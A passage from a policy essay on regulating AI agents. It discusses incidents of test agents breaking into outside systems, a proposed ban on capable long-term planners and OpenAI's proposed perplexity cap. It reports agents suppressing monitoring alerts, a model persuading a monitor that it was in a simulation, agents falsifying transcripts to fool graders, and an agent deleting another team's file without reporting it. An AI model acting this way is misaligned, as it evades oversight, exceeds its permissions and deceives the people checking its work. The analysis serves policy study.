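The highest share is about 5,000 times the lowest nonzero share, largely because the rows measure different things. AISI counted any potentially harmful action beyond the exercise, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. The runs are also not independent, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. Agents at OpenAI followed one another into the attack, and some at AISI reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

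These figures do not apply to ordinary use, where customers seldom ask an agent to attack a network and safeguards are on. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely there. It also tested the automatic checks that now replace most user approvals in Claude Code, and found that they would have blocked two of its three main incidents, which is a high miss rate for a safeguard that replaces human approval. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

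There is also a little evidence from agents that were not being tested. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The incidents show that such a failure can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will. A sensible regulator would change only the parts of an estimate that the new evidence affects. The shopping agent's 0.2% yearly chance of disaster, for example, came from multiplying three guesses: a 20% chance that attackers find a working instruction, a 10% chance that it spreads unnoticed and a 10% chance that banks fail to stop the payments. The Hugging Face case had no outside attacker and involved no bank, so it hardly affects the first and last guesses. It does affect the guess about unnoticed spread,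 because agents adopted goals from other agents' messages and OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the July message board appeared.

If the regulator raises the middle guess to 30%, the chance of disaster becomes 0.6%. The value of the agent that pays freely falls from £38m a year to −£2m, while the value of the version that needs approval falls only from £44m to £40m. Approval was already the better choice, but letting the agent pay freely is now worse than having no agent. The 30% is still a guess, and it would be too high for shopping agents that cannot leave each other messages. A regulator could ask the company whether its agents can do so.

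The lack of reports from other companies is weak evidence that their agents behave better. Anthropic found its cases by looking for them, and its first search was incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The tests also have benefits. They show what a model can do before its public release, and a government that reviews releases depends on such results. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the maker of the software, and gave Hugging Face's defenders access to its models. Banning the tests would leave those flaws for somebody else to find. A dangerous test should therefore be compared both with no test and with the same test under tighter containment. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations and now intends to do the same in this kind. OpenAI has accepted slower research in exchange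 for stricter controls. But its agents already had no direct internet access, which suggests that containment also needs someone to monitor it.

### The same tasks, different agents

The risk depends on the model as well as on containment, because some models try to break the rules far more often than others. In an analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not do so more often. AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence. If so, the number of operations used to train a model is a poor indicator of this danger.

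Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in a different simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks at a higher rate than two of its predecessors.

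The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

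Suppose two companies each sell an agent that screens job applicants, one built on GPT-6.2 Astra and the other on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The EU's AI Act puts both in the same high-risk tier because employers use them for the same purpose. If Gray Swan's rates applied to this work, the first would cheat in 8 of 1,000 tasks and the second in 628, perhaps by recording a reference check that it never made. The Act requires both providers to test their products, and a careful provider would discover the problem. It doesn't require this testing for a personal assistant outside the high-risk tier, however badly the underlying model behaves.

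How an agent is used still matters, because it determines how much a failure costs. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of tasks, at a cost of £1 each time, does an average of 63p of harm per task, while one that cheats in 0.8% of tasks, at £1,000 each time, does £8. Regulators could set a maximum failure rate for each use and require agents to pass a test showing that they meet it.

Gray Swan's figures are not yet suitable for that use. They combine trivial and serious cheating in one percentage, and a model's score on 25 scenarios may not predict how it would behave in a hiring department. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the questions are. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be explained by the choice of scenarios alone.

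### Which laws reached the tests

Most AI-specific rules begin to apply when a company sells or releases something. The model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In October The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act exempted such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

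The lawyers' argument is strong for OpenAI's internal model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June. The Commission could also argue that the exercise became a real-world test once the agents reached Hugging Face, though the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system in its intended role, and nobody planned for the agents to get there. However the Act is read, the exemption makes most sense for experiments that cannot hurt outsiders, and there is a good case for ending it once an experiment affects somebody else's computers.

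California's SB 53 comes closer, since developers must report critical safety incidents even if the model is unreleased, but it counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only where this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently to practise fooling the grader rather than OpenAI's staff. It is debatable whether this falsification meets the law's definition.

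When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on much older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but the attack looks easier to foresee if every major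 laboratory had identified the challenge.

California courts generally judge a nuisance by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social value of the activity. The court could therefore publicly weigh the danger of a test against its usefulness, with the burden of proof on the state. OpenAI can cite the limited damage, the tests' value for defence and the public thanks it received from Hugging Face's chief executive, while the state can cite the missed warnings. A court can also demand records, which METR could not do. Those records may help settle how OpenAI found out about the break-ins. The complaint says Hugging Face warned the company, but OpenAI credits its own security team.

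Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill cites the incident as an example and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. A switch would have been of limited use here. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was about a week old. AISI needed only about an hour after its alert to stop the misbehaviour there, which had begun three days earlier.

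So far, the laws applied most directly to these tests have been general ones that are based on harm, whether or not a product is on the market. Data protection law in Britain and the EU works similarly, and could apply to the user data that Opus 4.7 downloaded if some of it was about people there. But such laws are enforced late. California sued four months after the attack, and nothing in its suit would have made OpenAI watch its agents more closely in June.

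They may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Much of what California knows comes from reports that OpenAI chose to publish, and Anthropic might have avoided embarrassment by not searching 481 million records. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. A legal duty to do this would remove the advantage of not looking. It should cover tests as well as products, and it should require companies to report how many runs they searched, so that regulators can distinguish 10 incidents in 122 runs from 10 in a million.

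## Proposals to cap or forbid agency

Reporting duties and better containment would leave companies free to build ever more capable agents. Several researchers, and recently OpenAI's leaders, want to limit what companies build. They disagree about what to limit: how far ahead an agent plans, how much of its own program it controls, whether an AI system acts at all, or how capable it is.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

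Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make the strictest proposal. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. The argument has three premises:

1. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since they might switch it off before it reaches its goal.
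2. A sufficiently capable agent could succeed, with catastrophic results.
3. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in an agent that capable.

They conclude that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The first premise can hold even if the agent doesn't fear being switched off. Suppose an agent is trying to maximise a shop's profit over ten years, at $10,000 a year, and its owner plans to replace it after two. It earns $20,000 if it accepts replacement, but $95,000 if it spends $5,000 to prevent it. An agent that plans only one day ahead would gain nothing from preventing replacement, which is why the proposal concentrates on long planning horizons.

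The third premise rests on a dilemma. Giving an agent a real chance to escape makes the test itself dangerous, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed, but a capable agent may recognise a fake chance and behave well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become still more aware that they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose an agent behaves well in 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But the testers would not know how many of the tests it had recognised. If it recognised 950, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the bound rises to 6%.

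The same break-ins are also some evidence against the third premise, because the tests did uncover dangerous behaviour. They do not refute the argument, since Cohen and colleagues are writing about more capable agents than the ones tested. But the argument is not a reason to stop testing today's agents, because those tests still reveal a good deal.

### No full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents that write and run their own code. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later. They grade systems on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths through the program, and at the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs. At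 the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it uses only functions that a developer has supplied. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes new functions.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how the risks and benefits for 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, change as autonomy rises. It argues that risks to people grow as they hand over control, that an agent able to write any code could override the controls that remain, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset these risks. It concludes that developers should stop at semi-autonomous agents. Up to the fourth of the paper's five levels of autonomy, a developer can still, for example, block an agent from contacting third parties, but an agent that writes its own code might find a route nobody foresaw.

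They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The case supports human checks on decisions that could start a war, but it is less relevant to an agent that books flights.

The claim of no clear benefit is stronger than the authors' analysis supports. They accept that assistance increases at every level, and they list the benefits and risks without measuring either. Their definition is also hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run code. A literal ban on the fifth level would prohibit Claude Code. Elsewhere the authors define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to an isolated environment. The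 proposal then depends on whether the confinement works, and it failed at OpenAI in July.

### Intelligence without agency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Cohen's co-authors, has worked with another group on a replacement for agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. The paper argues that developers should build non-agentic systems like this because people could lose control of a highly capable system that has its own goals. It also argues that much of what society wants from AI is knowledge, which a system can supply without such goals.

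The system would have three main uses: helping scientists with their research, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping people learn how to build still smarter AI more safely. When checking a payment agent, for example, it might estimate a 3% chance that an invoice is fraudulent, and ordinary software would block the payment if the limit were 1%. The third use means that the proposal does not permanently rule out superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

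A system that only answers questions might still influence the world through its answers. If it forecasts a bank run, depositors who read the forecast may cause the run and make the forecast correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions, so that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. They suggest developers could also restrict the system to hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast.

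Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would allow some agents. He argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems that lack at least one of the three can provide most of the benefits while people stay in control. He therefore proposes the strictest rules for systems that combine all three, and says companies should not build highly capable ones for now. A self-driving taxi has high autonomy but can only drive, so it would face lighter rules than a general agent that could do most office jobs alone.

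This fits the experience with the EU's AI Act, whose tiers work fairly well for an autonomous agent that screens job applicants and badly for a general assistant. But a regulator would have to measure each property and decide how to combine them. If "high" meant at least 8 out of 10 on every scale, an agent that scored 7 on all three would not fall under the strictest rules, though it might be more dangerous than one in a well-guarded laboratory that scored 8 on each.

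### OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their main premise, that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". They also argue that a cautious company falls behind if its rivals do not slow down too. They conclude that the leading companies should agree on limits together and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

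They suggest perplexity as a measure, following a proposal that Pachocki had made a week or so earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Engineers record the probability, p, that the model gave to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next. For n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear at scores of around 0.70 to 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

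Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show how quickly developers might reach such a limit. OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but takes less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to invent a new way of monitoring AI.

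### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own scores, but argues that a limit based on such scores would have serious drawbacks. The score, also called pretraining loss, describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a second stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high marks.

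*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. This seems the most serious objection, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through many steps towards a goal. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents trained this way, and a cap on perplexity alone could produce more of them.

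Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so the logarithms add up to 1,400 for both. If one model splits the text into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,800, they score 0.70 and 0.50. Testing all models on the same text and scoring them per character would fix this.

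Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is therefore infinite, and it passes any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one.

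They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while a cap is in force. If these methods would have improved models by one point a month, a company's models could jump 12 points when a year-long cap ended. They still support the cap, because the delay gives safety research more time and a flawed standard can be improved. They would prefer a cap that also limited research into better training methods.

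According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. These measures track the danger more directly than perplexity does. However, the capability score is available only after training ends, while perplexity during pretraining gives some indication of how strong the finished model will be, so it is worth keeping as an early warning even if it makes a poor limit.

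### How easily a tool becomes an agent

A ban on agency needs a boundary that companies cannot easily evade. A developer could get around a ban on agents that plan a year ahead by running twelve agents for a month each, with each agent leaving notes for the next. A regulator could treat linked agents as one system, as the European Commission does in its draft guidelines on hiring software. Someone would still have to decide how long is "long-term" and how capable is "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing to control the resources used to build an agent, which a regulator can measure before the agent exists.

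A more awkward problem for non-agentic AI is that a user can turn it into an agent. Suppose a shopkeeper has access to a system that only answers questions. She could write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would most increase her profits, carries out the answer and reports the result. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. The precautions of Bengio and colleagues are meant to stop the system from developing its own goals, but they do not stop her from giving it one.

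Defenders of non-agentic AI can partly answer this by having the shopkeeper's program also query the system about how likely each action is to harm somebody, and skip the dangerous ones. A system without goals would have no reason to lie about this. A careless or malicious user would leave the question out, but a provider that runs the system on its own computers could include it every time and refuse to recommend harmful actions. Once the provider publishes the model's weights, however, anyone can remove the check. A policy of replacing agents with non-agentic AI would therefore need strict control over the weights of the most capable systems, including the supposedly harmless non-agentic ones.

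### What people would give up

The proposals would cost their users very different things.

| Proposal | What people keep | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Chatbots, narrow tools and agents for short tasks | Highly capable agents that run a business or a research programme for years |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that use tools chosen by a developer | Agents that build whatever tool a new problem needs |
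| Bengio and colleagues | Predictions, explanations and checks on other agents | Having the most capable AI carry out the work |
| Aguirre | Systems that lack at least one of the three properties | One system that can do most jobs by itself |
| OpenAI | Everything below the current limit | Earlier access to what stronger models could discover |

The woman who is losing her sight would be worst off under the proposal to replace agents entirely with non-agentic AI, because it could not pay her rent while she was in hospital. None of the other proposals clearly forbids an AI from doing this, because paying rent requires neither long-term planning nor exceptional intelligence.

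A good substitute makes it reasonable to forbid an agent at a lower level of risk. The shopping agent gives a rough example. Suppose an advice-only version saves each user £30 a year instead of £60, because many people never act on the advice, but cannot cause the £10 billion disaster. Its million users gain £30m a year. The agent that needs approval for each payment is worth £46m − £1,000m × q, where q is the yearly chance of disaster without approval. That value falls to £30m when q reaches 1.6%, and above that level the advice-only version is the best choice. Without it, the regulator would have kept the agent that needs approval until q reached 4.6%, then forbidden it without a replacement.

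### How much risk is growth worth?

The benefits at stake would be far larger if advanced AI made the whole economy grow faster. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of human extinction such growth could justify. In his simple model, each period of using advanced AI raises consumption by about g, set at 10%, and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society should continue as long as

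v < g ÷ δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, then g ÷ δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar of spending matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast the extra dollar loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

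| γ | Periods of use | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 2, for example, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Setting v equal to 10 gives c = 1.57, which takes 4.5 periods to reach at 10% growth per period.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ falls to 5. Since v is 6, society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7% per period. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so a government can't use the model to decide whether to stop. The model does show that similar guesses about the risk can lead to opposite decisions.

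Faster growth can justify only a limited risk of extinction. With γ at 2, a person's wellbeing in the model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Better medicine could justify a larger risk, because lives that AI saves count in the same units as lives it might end. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduced mortality, society might reasonably accept large existential risks.

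The model also gives a reason why rich and poor people might disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4% per period, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept only up to about 0.8%. A limit set by wealthy countries could therefore be too cautious for people in poorer countries, who would have no say in it.

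The simple model leaves out much of what regulators can do. It assumes that growth comes with a fixed risk, so spending on safety cannot reduce the danger. Jones has since studied how much to spend on safety, in a paper listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). The model also ignores disasters that leave people alive but powerless. Everything in it happens at once, so society cannot try the AI briefly and learn how dangerous it is.

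It also leaves out a safer kind of AI, though one is easy to add. Suppose non-agentic AI produced half the growth, 5%, at a quarter of the risk, 0.25%. Then g ÷ δ would be 20, and with γ at 2 society would use it until consumption had tripled, at a total risk of about 5%. With the more dangerous AI, society would stop once consumption had risen by 57%, at a total risk of 4%. Under these assumptions, giving up half the growth is worthwhile whenever it removes more than half of the risk. The calculation ignores the longer wait, which would matter to someone whose illness a faster AI might have cured.

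### Companies and countries that refuse

Jones's model has one decision-maker for the whole world, but a real limit would have to bind rivals. According to their article's abstract, Cohen and colleagues propose requiring developers to report on their agents and controlling production. Such a rule has an advantage over controls on release because it covers models that a company keeps for itself, such as the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

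Controlling computing power is the obvious way to enforce a ban on building certain AI models, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Inspectors would also have to look at how companies train their models, and Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training programs and data. OpenAI's proposal is much less developed on this point. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

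Companies have voluntarily shown some restraint. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. But such restraint can be temporary. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues observed that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, for fear that one might drain a bank account. By the end of 2026, Meta was offering an agent that shops for its users, although Meta says the agent asks before taking important actions.

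Competition between countries is harder to manage because no authority can fine them all. Aguirre replies that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build a system it cannot control. How far this persuades a government depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. For example, two countries might each value a lead over the other at 50, falling behind at -50, and a loss of control by either country at -1,000. If building the system carries a 10% chance of losing control, a country that builds it takes on an expected loss of 100 to improve its position by 50. Each should then refrain whatever the other does, as Aguirre argues.

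If the chance is only 2%, a country that builds loses 20 from the risk but gains 50 in position, so both build. Neither gets ahead, and together they create a 4% chance of disaster, an expected loss of about 40 for each. Both would do better under an agreement not to build, but each would be tempted to break it in secret. To detect cheating, they would need inspectors in each other's data centres, and a government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to admit them.
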